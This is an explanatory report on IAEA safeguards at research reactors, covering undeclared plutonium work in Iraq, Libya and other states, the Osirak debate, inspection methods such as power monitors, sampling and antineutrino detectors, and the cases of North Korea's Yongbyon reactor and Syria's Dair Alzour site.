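Inspectors learned of this work only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear activities and gave the IAEA far wider inspection rights than the safeguards agreement did. Iraq's first declaration denied having any weapons-usable material. When inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May, they found bombed buildings stripped of equipment and signs that records had been burned. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had separated plutonium and had a much larger programme to enrich uranium. According to a United Nations document on the fourth inspection, in July and August, an Iraqi list confirmed a secret plan to make several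 kilograms of uranium oxide, irradiate it in the IRT-5000 and separate a few grams of plutonium. Inspectors arranged for the plutonium to leave Iraq in September.

Iraq had also prepared to misuse fuel that inspectors had counted correctly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build a weapon within six months. The work fell several months behind schedule, and Allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors learned of the plan only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. The risk came from the type of fuel. If the reactors had been converted earlier to low-enriched uranium, Iraq would have had to enrich the fuel further before it could build a bomb.

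### Tajura

Libya's experiments went undetected for longer. Milojevich, Creasy and Martinson report in *Enhancing Research Reactor Safeguards Through the Use of Mailbox Declarations* that between 1984 and 1990 Libya made several dozen small uranium oxide targets and irradiated them in its 10 MW reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, without telling the IAEA. Staff processed some of the targets in the hot cells of a neighbouring laboratory and separated plutonium from at least two.

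Each target contained only grams of uranium, which would yield milligrams of plutonium at most. That was too little for a weapon, but the work gave Libyan staff practice in irradiating uranium and handling the product. Libya later moved on to uranium enrichment. The full extent of its programme became known abroad only in 2003, when its leader, Muammar Qadhafi, admitted that Libya had broken its NPT commitments. The last of these irradiations had taken place 13 years earlier.

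### Seven cases

Reid and colleagues count seven states whose failures to meet safeguards requirements at research reactors or associated facilities came before the IAEA's board.

| State | Year reported to the board | Main activity | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret irradiation and reprocessing of uranium | Iraqi statements during inspections ordered by the Security Council |
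| Romania | 1992 | Secret reprocessing of irradiated material in hot cells | Romania's own disclosure |
| Iran | 2003 | Undeclared irradiation of uranium for plutonium and isotope experiments | Iranian statements after the IAEA followed up outside leads |
| Libya | 2004 | Undeclared irradiation of uranium for plutonium experiments | Libya's own disclosure |
| South Korea | 2004 | Undeclared reprocessing and misreporting of irradiated fuel | South Korea's own disclosure and environmental samples |
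| Egypt | 2005 | Undeclared irradiation of uranium for isotope production | Analysis of published information |
| Syria | 2010 | Unreported experiments with uranium at a small reactor near Damascus | Environmental samples and Syrian statements after the IAEA followed up outside leads |

The amounts in all seven cases were orders of magnitude below those that safeguards aim to detect. As of 2016, no state was known to have obtained kilograms of weapons material by misusing a safeguarded research reactor. The inspectors had therefore not failed by the IAEA's own standard. However, these are only the cases that came to light, and the table attributes none of them to routine fuel counts.

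The states' motives also differed. The board did not refer South Korea or Egypt to the Security Council, because it did not consider their activities a serious enough proliferation concern. But in Iraq, Libya and Iran, the experiments were part of wider undeclared programmes. Reid and colleagues argue that finding the experiments early might have exposed or deterred the rest of those programmes, which is a good reason to take even gram quantities of plutonium seriously.

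None of the seven had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This is weaker evidence for the protocol than it may seem, because much of the activity predated it.

Some reactor misuse may not breach a safeguards agreement. Iran irradiated bismuth to make polonium-210, which has civilian uses but can also be used in a nuclear weapon's neutron source. Bismuth and polonium are not legally nuclear material, so accountancy does not cover them. Inspectors who notice such an experiment may still learn something about a state's intentions.

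All seven cases involved reactors cooled and moderated by ordinary water, but a heavy-water reactor in Taiwan also caused concern in the 1970s and 1980s. Taiwan reportedly agreed to shut down the 40 MW reactor in 1988. The IAEA's board never received an accusation of misuse, and Taiwan's later safeguards record has been good.

### Could inspectors have caught misuse at Osirak?

The best-known argument over research-reactor inspections concerns Osirak, also called Tammuz-1, a 40 MW materials-testing reactor that Iraq bought from France in 1976 and never operated. Israel bombed it at Tuwaitha in June 1981, shortly before start-up, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq denied this.

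Osirak's own fuel would have produced very little plutonium, because France had contracted to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which contains hardly any uranium-238. To make more, Iraq would have had to place natural uranium around the core. Albright reports that Iraqi scientists calculated in 1979 that this could yield at most 2 kg of plutonium a year. He also reports unofficial French estimates of about twice that and Israeli estimates of about four times that. Making 8 kg would therefore have taken about four years by the Iraqi estimate, two by the French and one by the Israeli.

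Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned after the bombing, told a US Senate committee that month that safeguards would probably have failed. Inspectors would have come only a few times a year, on dates Iraq knew in advance, and Iraq could refuse inspectors of particular nationalities. The inspectors' job was to verify the declared fuel, and they had little authority to look for undeclared uranium.

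Hans Grümm, who then headed the IAEA's safeguards department, disagreed. The agency had not yet settled its arrangements for the reactor once it was running, and he expected them to include cameras and more frequent visits. Defenders of the reactor also pointed out that French technicians were due to work there for several years and that Iraq depended on France for fuel.

The quantities support Grümm's position for a bomb's worth of plutonium. Uranium irradiated briefly enough to give weapon-grade plutonium contains about 1 kg of it per tonne, so producing 8 kg would have meant irradiating roughly 8 tonnes of natural uranium, which the French staff could hardly have overlooked. But they were there only temporarily, and after they left, detection would have depended on how often inspectors came and whether the cameras worked.

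Later events at the same site partly support Richter. Inspectors visited twice a year and did not discover the uranium that Iraq irradiated in the IRT-5000. But Iraq irradiated only grams, so their failure is little evidence of whether they would have noticed tonnes. No one can settle the argument now, because Osirak never operated under the inspections that Grümm had in mind.

Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, told Albright that France wanted Iraq to accept a much less enriched fuel called "caramel", and in return would let Iraq take part in developing a French enrichment process. Iraq refused. Caramel fuel would have removed the danger of Iraq seizing fresh fuel and using it directly in a weapon, but Iraq could still have irradiated natural uranium beside the core.

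After the attack, Iraq decided to pursue a replacement reactor and uranium enrichment, and to keep any work outside safeguards strictly secret. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the enrichment programme, later told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the bombing. But he had reasons to portray the attack as counterproductive, and Iraqi scientists had been evaluating enrichment before 1981. Iraq also designed a 40 MW heavy-water reactor that could have made about 8 to 10 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that this project began after talks with France about rebuilding Osirak broke down in 1984 or 1985. Iraq stopped the project in 1988, while it was still at the design stage.

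### The 25 MW threshold

The IAEA could not give every research reactor the attention that critics demanded for Osirak, so it concentrated on the largest. In *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996), Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm of the agency's safeguards department cite studies showing that a reactor below about 25 MW could not produce a significant quantity of plutonium in one year. The rule of thumb of 1 gram per megawatt-day leads to a similar result. A 25 MW reactor would need 320 days at full power to produce that quantity, and few research reactors run for so much of the year.

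Only about 10 of the roughly 180 research reactors and critical assemblies then under safeguards exceeded 25 MW. (A critical assembly is an experimental arrangement of fuel that sustains a chain reaction at almost no power.) At those 10 or so, inspectors had to check that the operator had not secretly made a significant quantity of plutonium, or of uranium-233, another weapons material, which forms when thorium absorbs neutrons. They could do this by one of several methods:

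- analysing the reactor's design and operation to see whether such production was feasible;
- confirming with cameras, seals or power monitors that the reactor had stayed shut down or had not run for long enough;
- using containment and surveillance to confirm that nobody had inserted undeclared uranium or thorium, or removed it after irradiation;
- comparing the reactor's consumption of fresh fuel and the burn-up of its spent fuel with its declared operation.

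At reactors below 25 MW, inspectors made the usual checks of fuel and design information but did not have to make these additional checks. They inspected a site monthly if it held more than a significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and quarterly if it held that much in its core or spent fuel. If the total was below a significant quantity, they normally came once a year, or twice at some larger reactors.

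*Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Schanfein and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 2003 IAEA policy under which inspectors did not have to look for undeclared production at smaller reactors until the measures for larger ones were fully in place.

The threshold is sensible if the aim is to catch a state making a bomb's worth of plutonium in a year. It is much less suited to finding early experiments, and both the IRT-5000 (5 MW) and Tajura (10 MW) were well below it. A state might also accumulate plutonium over several years. By the same rule of thumb, a 10 MW reactor could make at most about 3.7 kg a year, although most reactors of that size would make far less because they run irregularly and have limited room for targets.

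The IAEA's newer plans for individual states let it give a small reactor more attention if the state also has hot cells or relevant skills. One of its senior inspectors told IAEA Bulletin in 2019 that a reactor's low power does not make it a low concern.

### Measuring a reactor's heat

Many of the larger reactors have an instrument called an advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which inspectors use to check whether the reactor ran as declared. It measures how fast water flows through the main cooling circuit and how much the reactor warms it. Heat output is then

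power = mass of water per second × specific heat of water × rise in temperature.

It takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C, so a reactor that warms water flowing through it at 600 kg per second by 10°C is giving off about 25 MW.

Inspectors can add up the readings over time to get the total energy released, which limits how much plutonium the reactor can have made. A 25 MW reactor that ran at full power for 100 days released 2,500 megawatt-days and could have made about 2.5 kg, using a rule of thumb of about one gram per megawatt-day. If the operator declared 100 days at full power but the monitor recorded 200, the limit would double to 5 kg and inspectors would want an explanation. For a real reactor, they would replace the rule of thumb with a calculation for its core.

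The IAEA monitors the reactor's heat with its own sensors and seals the equipment. Rearranging the core can confuse instruments that measure radiation, but heat measurements still work. The monitor can also show when an operator runs the reactor in unusually short cycles, perhaps to obtain purer plutonium. In some cases it can send data off-site, so inspectors need to visit less often.

The monitor provides only an upper limit. A reactor can run exactly as declared while some of its neutrons irradiate unreported uranium, and its heat output will look much the same, so inspectors still need to watch what goes in and out of the reactor.

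It is also a poor fit for many small reactors. Some of them, up to about 2 MW, are cooled by the natural circulation of the pool water and have no cooling circuit for the sensors. A training reactor that runs for a few hours at a time has no regular pattern that would make a deviation stand out. Curtis and colleagues considered detectors for antineutrinos, particles that escape from any working reactor, but judged them not yet ready for this use. They thought the cost of extra monitoring at small reactors would probably discourage its adoption.

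### Proposals for closer checks, and their adoption

Reid and colleagues thought that detecting misuse depended more on the frequency and intensity of inspections than on new technology. They meant their recommendations for reactors that looked important in the context of a particular state's nuclear programme, because applying the same strict regime everywhere would waste the agency's limited budget.

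Inspectors could already use environmental sampling at hot cells. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for traces of nuclear material. Separating plutonium nearly always leaves traces, so the method can work even when the quantity is far below 8 kg. The IAEA's board accepted in 1995 that the agency could use the method under existing agreements, and it later proved useful in South Korea and Syria. The 2016 study recommended more frequent sampling and, in exceptional cases, taking samples from waste tanks.

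Sampling cannot show how much material passed through a cell or for what purpose. Cutting up a single fuel rod to study its condition can leave traces similar to those of a larger operation. A positive result therefore gives inspectors reason to ask questions and examine records, but would rarely prove a violation by itself.

Inspectors also need the right to enter the cell. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, they can take samples there during routine inspections if the IAEA and the state have designated it a "strategic point", an agreed place for regular checks. They can also take samples during design information verification if the reactor's declared boundary includes the cell. Otherwise, the agency may have to request a special inspection. The Additional Protocol makes sampling much easier by giving inspectors access to any place on the site.

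This is why the study heavily emphasized design information verification. Inspectors often had to work from incomplete questionnaires. Reid and colleagues wanted states to include hot cells in the declared boundary, even those in another building, and wanted inspectors to look specifically for places that could hold targets and for more cooling than the reactor needs.

The most substantial new proposal was the mailbox declaration. An operator would regularly enter the reactor's power, planned experiments, and movements of fuel and targets into a secure electronic system, after which neither the operator nor the IAEA could change the entries. Inspectors would arrive at short notice or unannounced and compare the latest entries with what they found. Because the operator would have to make each entry before knowing whether anyone would check it, a false entry would be risky even if visits were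 rare.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection and a week's notice of a design check, although the model agreement also permits some unannounced inspections. For unannounced inspections, the state must cooperate in practical ways, such as by giving inspectors multiple-entry visas.

Milojevich and colleagues suggested that the declarations contain monthly entries for low-priority reactors, weekly entries for medium-priority reactors and daily entries for high-priority ones. Operators of high-priority reactors would also report the hourly positions of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and regulate the chain reaction. A uranium target also absorbs neutrons, so the operator has to adjust the rods to compensate. Preliminary modelling at Texas A&M University indicated that, in some cases, rod positions might reveal irradiation on the scale of past violations.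 This would improve on the power monitor if inspectors could reliably distinguish such irradiation from legitimate experiments that also affect the rods.

The IAEA already receives mailbox declarations from enrichment plants, fuel factories and power reactors that refuel while running. Milojevich and colleagues, writing some time after the 2016 study, noted that the agency did not use them at research reactors. US officials were still presenting the idea as a proposal in 2019. *Mailbox approaches for research reactors safeguards* (Lockwood, Goodman and Adams, 2019) discussed it together with placing pieces of hafnium, a metal, in the core to record total neutron exposure.

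## North Korea's Yongbyon reactor and the reconstruction of its past

Iraq and Libya separated only small amounts of plutonium, using reactors that inspectors already visited. North Korea's main reactor, at the Yongbyon nuclear centre north of Pyongyang, started running in 1986, but inspectors first saw it about six years later and had to work out how much plutonium it had already made. North Korea had joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until the spring of 1992.

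### A reactor suited to making plutonium

The Yongbyon reactor follows a British design called Magnox, after the magnesium alloy that encases the fuel. Gas cools the core and graphite moderates it, so North Korea could fuel the reactor with natural uranium and build it with its own industry. In *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013) put its heat output at about 20 MW, below the commonly quoted 25 MW. They note that Britain developed the type to make both electricity and weapon-grade plutonium.

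Yongbyon's Magnox reactor is a poor power station. Magnox reactors need 4 to 6 MW of heat for each megawatt of electricity, while light-water reactors need about 3. The magnesium alloy that encases their fuel also corrodes in water, so the operator can't leave spent fuel in a pool for decades and must either encapsulate or reprocess it. This gives a state a civilian reason to own a reprocessing plant. North Korea built one near the reactor and called it the Radiochemical Laboratory.

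North Korea also planned two larger reactors of the same type, with electrical outputs of 50 MW at Yongbyon and 200 MW at Taechon. The design may also have spread to Syria, where the United States later identified a similar building at Dair Alzour.

### What the samples showed in 1992

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990. It said it had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods removed during a 70-day shutdown in 1989. But 70 days was long enough to replace at least half of the core, and possibly all of it. If North Korea had replaced the whole core, the old fuel would have contained about 8.8 kg of plutonium, according to Christensen and colleagues.

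The inspectors took samples by wiping surfaces in the Radiochemical Laboratory, and also sampled the declared plutonium and the waste. Laboratories could then use these samples to test North Korea's account.

One test measured the plutonium's age. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio between the two shows when the plutonium was last purified. By mid-1992, plutonium from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990 would have lost about 9 percent of its plutonium-241, compared with about 14 percent for material separated in 1989 and about 5 percent for material separated in 1991. The samples indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

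The laboratories also compared the separated plutonium with the traces of plutonium that reprocessing leaves in the waste. Reprocessing is a chemical process and does not change the proportions of the isotopes, so the two should match if they came from the same fuel. North Korea's samples did not match, which suggested that the country had separated plutonium it had not shown to the inspectors.

The precision of these methods seems to have surprised North Korean officials, who might have refused the sampling had they expected it. The Office of Technology Assessment said that the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit the facilities where the IAEA took its samples. The IAEA could get access that a hostile government could not because it is an international body.

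But the samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had. The inspectors' data were consistent with any amount from the declared 90 grams to perhaps 14 kg (1.75 significant quantities).

### The special inspection that North Korea refused

Sampling the waste could have narrowed this range. Reprocessing leaves fission products in the waste, and their amount depends on how much fuel the reprocessing plant has processed and how long that fuel spent in the reactor. The IAEA therefore wanted to sample all the waste, including any at two places near the plant that North Korea had not declared as waste stores. North Korea said one of them, known as Building 500, was a military installation and exempt from safeguards.

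In February 1993, nine months after the initial declaration, the IAEA called for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it became the first country to announce that it would leave the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

The case went to the United Nations Security Council, which declined to take enforcement action. Some critics of the IAEA wanted a tougher United Nations body to take over such investigations, and the Office of Technology Assessment used North Korea as a counterexample. The IAEA had found the discrepancies, confronted the government and pressed for access, but the Council did not act. A new inspection body would have answered to much the same governments.

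Christensen and colleagues suggest that the demand for a special inspection may have been counterproductive, citing the memoirs of Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA. The demand did bring on the withdrawal crisis, but without it the agency would have had to leave unchallenged a declaration that its own measurements contradicted.

### The 1994 refuelling

Inspectors could also investigate what had happened in 1989 by examining the fuel still in the reactor. The core held about 50 tonnes of uranium in some 8,000 rods, and the IAEA wanted to set aside about 300 of them, chosen by position, when North Korea next unloaded the reactor. Inspectors could then estimate each rod's burn-up from the gamma rays of caesium-137, a fission product that accumulates as the uranium splits.

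If North Korea's account was true, most rods had been in the core since 1986 and a few hundred only since 1989. The newer rods would have noticeably lower burn-up than their neighbours. If it had replaced the entire core, all the rods would be the same age, and burn-up would fall smoothly from the centre of the core to its edge. A larger partial replacement would produce abrupt changes in burn-up in many more places than North Korea's account implied.

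The average burn-up alone would not have been enough to verify North Korea's declaration, because North Korea could have run a second core at higher power after 1989 until its burn-up matched the declared figure. Christensen and colleagues calculate that this would have required a heat output of up to 18 MW at times when North Korea declared about 8 MW.

Inspectors also had to know where in the core each rod had been. Rods at the centre receive more neutrons than those at the edge, so a low burn-up might mean that a rod was new or that it had been near the edge. The sample had to be fairly large as well. If the operators had replaced 300 of the 8,000 rods, a random sample of 300 would on average include only 11 of the replacements.

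An expert at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told Christensen and colleagues that the gamma measurements could determine burn-up to within 5 percent, given good calibration data. None of the experts they interviewed would say how precisely the method could have determined the amount of missing plutonium.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading the core without letting inspectors select the rods. The operators worked quickly and appear to have deliberately destroyed any record of where each rod had been. Inspectors could watch but could not take useful measurements. In June the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, said the ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded". Inspectors could still have measured the rods' burn-up later, but they could no longer reconstruct the pattern of burn-up across the core.

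The reactor's graphite may still hold a record of its past operation. The graphite stays in place when the fuel changes, and it contains traces of boron and titanium whose isotope ratios shift as they absorb neutrons. Steve Fetter, an American arms-control scholar, proposed in 1993 that inspectors could use these shifts to estimate the total plutonium a reactor had made. Researchers tested the idea at a British reactor, and their estimate was accurate to within 1 to 5 percent. Inspectors would have to drill into the graphite at a few hundred points, which they could do only with extensive North Korean cooperation.

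### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea ended the crisis in October 1994 by signing the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor, the two larger ones under construction and the Radiochemical Laboratory. The IAEA sealed equipment and kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously. In return, North Korea was to receive two light-water reactors with a combined electrical output of about 2,000 MW, and heavy fuel oil until the first was ready.

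Workers used American equipment to can the 8,000 corroding rods, which then stayed in storage under IAEA surveillance. Canning removed the safety argument for reprocessing the rods, but their plutonium remained in North Korea. Christensen and colleagues calculate that the rods contained nearly 28 kg of it, more than three significant quantities.

A freeze is much easier to verify than normal operation. The reactor was supposed to stay cold and the reprocessing plant idle, and no fuel was supposed to move. Inspectors therefore didn't have to estimate burn-up or distinguish legitimate fuel movements from suspicious ones.

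The agreement postponed the dispute about the past. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA that its first declaration was accurate and complete until it was due to receive the key nuclear components of the new reactors. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Christensen and colleagues that the main US objective throughout had been to stop further plutonium production. The IAEA would therefore have to wait years to investigate the past, and some of the best evidence was already gone.

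### Were the light-water reactors a safer design?

Supporters of the deal described light-water reactors as more resistant to proliferation than the graphite reactors they would replace, for reasons other than the amount of plutonium they make. Two large light-water reactors would produce about 400 kg of plutonium a year. By the rule of thumb for natural-uranium fuel, the small Yongbyon reactor could make about 6 kg a year if it ran 80 percent of the time. If North Korea had finished the other two graphite reactors, all three together might have made 300 to 450 kg a year by the same rule, and somewhat less in practice. The exchange would therefore not have greatly reduced the amount of plutonium that North Korea's planned reactors could make, and the new reactors could have made far more than its one working reactor.

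A light-water reactor would still have had advantages. In normal operation, its fuel would stay in the reactor long enough to make the plutonium in it less suitable for weapons. The fuel's casing does not corrode quickly in water, so the operator would not need to reprocess the fuel. North Korea would also have depended on foreign suppliers for enriched fuel, and inspectors could have sealed each core between refuellings, as they do at Bushehr.

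Most of these advantages depended on the terms of the deal, because unloading the fuel early would yield weapon-grade plutonium, as it would at Bushehr. Henry Sokolski, a former US Defense Department official, argued in 1993 that inspections could not give enough warning in a country with reprocessing or enrichment plants, so such a country should be limited to activities that left it years from a bomb. By that standard, closing the Radiochemical Laboratory reduced the danger more than changing the type of reactor did.

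North Korea never received the reactors, but it later built a much smaller light-water reactor at Yongbyon. It also has enrichment plants, so it does not need foreign fuel, and no inspectors can seal the core. In 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that this reactor, "like any nuclear reactor, can produce plutonium", according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Second North Korean nuclear reactor appears to be using fuel*. The "safer design" claim is reasonable for a light-water reactor with imported fuel, regular inspections and no reprocessing plant nearby, but much weaker for the one North Korea now has. In the later negotiations over Iran's Arak reactor, the parties chose to redesign the existing heavy-water reactor instead.

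### The end of the freeze

In October 2002, US officials confronted North Korea over a secret uranium enrichment programme, which monitoring of the plutonium freeze could not have revealed. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. In December, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained because the rest had passed in 1993.

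The inspectors reported the breach at once, but this did not stop North Korea from reprocessing the canned rods. It did not need to run the reactor first, because the freeze had left it with fuel that already contained plutonium. It tested its first nuclear explosive in 2006.

The freeze still had a considerable effect. If the small reactor had run at 20 MW for 80 percent of the time over eight years, it alone could have made roughly 45 kg more plutonium. The agreement also stopped work on the two much larger reactors. Inspectors later returned to Yongbyon under a new round of agreements, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

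### What an antineutrino detector could have shown

Christensen and colleagues used the 1994 crisis to test a form of monitoring that does not require access to the fuel. As fission fragments decay, they emit antineutrinos, about six per fission. Antineutrinos pass through almost anything, so an operator cannot block them. Their number indicates the reactor's power, and their energies indicate roughly how much of the fission comes from plutonium, because plutonium's fragments emit a slightly different spectrum from uranium's.

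The study assumed a 5-tonne detector filled with a scintillator, a material that flashes when a charged particle passes through it. Occasionally an antineutrino strikes a proton in the detector and produces a positron and a neutron. The positron causes one flash, and the neutron's capture causes another a moment later. This pair of flashes distinguishes the event from most other radiation. Such a detector would record about 95,000 events a year if placed outside the building, 20 metres from the Yongbyon reactor. A real detector would miss some events, so it might need to weigh nearly 10 tonnes, but it would still fit in a standard shipping container.

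A detector placed at the reactor in 1992, when inspections began, could not have shown directly whether North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, because by 1992 the power and burn-up would have been the same either way. The study therefore looked at other places where the IAEA could have put detectors with the access it had. One was beside the IRT, a small Soviet-supplied research reactor 1.2 km away that had been under safeguards since 1977. A detector there could have measured the larger reactor's power while the IRT was shut down, which was about 100 days each year. Other detectors could have looked for antineutrinos from long-lived fission products in reprocessing waste.

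| Detector position | What it could have detected | Time needed | Background relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m from the graphite reactor | Burn-up of the core then in use, to within about 15 percent | About two years | Well below it |
| At the IRT, 1.2 km away | Whether the graphite reactor ran at 8 or 18 MW after 1989 | Two shutdowns of 100 days | Hundreds of times higher, or more |
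| 25 m from waste at the reprocessing plant | Waste from a complete core | 55 days | Hundreds to thousands of times higher |
| 80 m from Building 500 | Waste from a complete core | More than 10 years | Not stated separately |

The detection times for waste are for a "two-sigma" result, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20, and they ignore background radiation. Christensen and colleagues assumed that North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989 and kept the waste at the reprocessing plant. If so, they conclude, the IAEA would have known by the end of 1993 that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for at least one bomb, months before the unloading destroyed the evidence in the core.

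The measurements that would have answered the question were the hardest to make. Cosmic rays produce events in a surface detector that look like those caused by antineutrinos. The real signal is strong enough to stand out beside the reactor, but near the waste the detector would record only about nine real events in a year, among thousands of false ones. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that no detector could filter out enough of the false events, either in the 1990s or when they wrote. North Korea would also have had to allow the detectors, knowing what they could reveal, and might have found ways to defeat them.

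The method looks more promising for future monitoring than for settling what happened in 1989. A detector running since the reactor's start-up would have shown when the fuel's burn-up no longer matched the energy the reactor had released. After a gap in its data, it could still have measured burn-up afresh, though less precisely. The study found the method most suitable for reactors with a heat output of 100 to 1,000 MW. Above that, detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days would be difficult, so the method would have been of limited use at the large light-water reactors promised to North Korea.

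Detectors have improved since 2013. The American PROSPECT experiment, then in development, has since measured antineutrinos at ground level, less than 10 metres from an 85 MW research reactor in Tennessee. This shows that a detector can monitor a reactor from close by when the operator cooperates, but it is far from showing that one could find a few tonnes' worth of old reprocessing waste. As of 2026, the IAEA does not appear to use antineutrino detectors in routine inspections.

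### Watching Yongbyon from space

The IAEA now follows Yongbyon mainly through satellite images and open sources (*N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 18 November 2026, Grossi told the agency's board that the old reactor "likely continues to operate in its seventh irradiation cycle". He was less tentative about the light-water reactor, which he said had been running since the end of April, after a shutdown (quoted at length in Birchall, 2026, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment*).

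Heat is the most useful sign that a reactor is running, and at Yongbyon much of it leaves in water. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies told Kuhn (2021) that a jet of water from a pipe showed that North Korea was cooling the reactor, which meant it was running. Thermal images can also show whether the water is warm.

Analysts can still disagree about what a discharge means. The IAEA (2023) reported a strong flow of water from the light-water reactor's cooling system from mid-October that year. When the water turned warm, the agency took this as a sign that the reactor had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, but it could not confirm this without access. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pyongyang appears to be modernizing its Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2025) reports that analysts at 38 North, a US website on North Korea, saw another discharge in thermal images two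 years later and thought the reactor might still be undergoing tests before regular operation. Both readings could be right, because a reactor can start, stop and start again during such tests.

Analysts can sometimes infer reprocessing from how long a plant is active. The Radiochemical Laboratory appeared to operate from mid-February to early July 2021. The IAEA judged that these five months were long enough to reprocess a full batch of spent fuel, and longer than waste treatment or maintenance would have taken (reported in Global Issues' *IAEA ‘deeply troubled’ by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (2021)). This inference is sensible but far weaker than the evidence from 1992, when inspectors had samples of the plutonium.

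The amount of plutonium is harder still to establish. For a more recent campaign, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimated 4 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but called the figure uncertain. Analysts can estimate the reactor's running time from its discharges, but they have to guess its average power, how much fuel the operators removed and how much plutonium they recovered. The institute also notes that steam at the reprocessing plant can accompany either plutonium separation or later waste treatment.

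Satellites reveal less about enrichment, because a centrifuge plant gives off little heat and its roof hides its contents. In 2026, the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by matching satellite images with photographs that North Korea had published, according to Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*. North Korea then extended the original enrichment building between mid-September and late October. Sam Lair, the researcher who first spotted the work, thought the extension might hold more centrifuges, but told reporters it could also hold offices, control equipment or storage (Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns*).

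## Dair Alzour in Syria and the duty to report a reactor before it is built

The Syrian building that resembled the Yongbyon reactor stood near the Euphrates, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and others call al-Kibar. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. Syria had never reported it to the IAEA. Over the next seven weeks, Syrian crews removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left and buried it.

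The IAEA's director general told the board about the Dair Alzour site in June 2008. Governments had alleged that the building was a gas-cooled graphite reactor, that North Korea had helped to build it, and that it had not yet received any fuel. Inspectors visited that month, and Syria then stopped cooperating on the question. The agency had to use one visit, some images, purchase records and a few samples to work out what the building had been. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) gives the agency's conclusions. It also records the director general's regret that nobody had told the agency about the site in time, and that the building was attacked before inspectors could establish the facts.

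### Signs of a reactor

Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 showed the building's dimensions, which were comparable to those of the 25 MW reactor at Yongbyon once analysts allowed for the large part below ground. A photograph from a member state supported the allegation that Syria had added sections of wall and roof to disguise the building's shape.

The bombing exposed the interior, and two governments gave the IAEA images taken shortly afterwards. The agency identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel, all of which a reactor of this type needs. The agency also obtained its own radar image, which was a useful check because the two governments may have had a stake in the answer. It matched their images as far as its resolution allowed. From these images and published photographs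 of a reactor vessel, the agency estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and a heat output of at least 25 MW, enough to make a significant quantity of plutonium in roughly a year.

Inspectors could examine part of the cooling system. The river pumps had enough capacity for a 25 MW reactor, and before the attack a pipe had run from the building back to the river, downstream of the intake. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km to the east. But the pumps were not connected to that plant until after the bombing, when Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the plant. This is probably the strongest evidence that the building was a reactor, because a missile building has no use for so much river water and Syria changed the pipes in a way that fit its explanation.

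The samples were less conclusive. They contained many particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which suggested some kind of nuclear work, but the IAEA could not determine where the particles came from. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel. The graphite particles were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor, and the steel could have had other uses.

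Purchase records also suggested that Syria was building a reactor. Syrian organisations had sought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. After the bombing, the commission asked for deliveries to stop and left the rest of the order uncollected.

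### Syria's explanation

Syria said the building was a military installation that had nothing to do with nuclear work. The IAEA compared Syria's main statements with the evidence it had:

| What Syria said | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit the assembly, storage or launching of missiles |
| The area had too little electricity for a nuclear facility | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and its working pumps alone used a significant fraction of the power such a reactor needs |
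| The uranium came from the missiles that destroyed the building | The shape and distribution of the particles made this unlikely |
| The barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | The shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration |

Syria supplied no documents to support its account. It also argued that it owed the IAEA no further information because the site was military, much as North Korea had argued about Building 500. The IAEA replied that comprehensive safeguards agreements contain no exemption for military sites, and offered to arrange access that would protect unrelated secrets.

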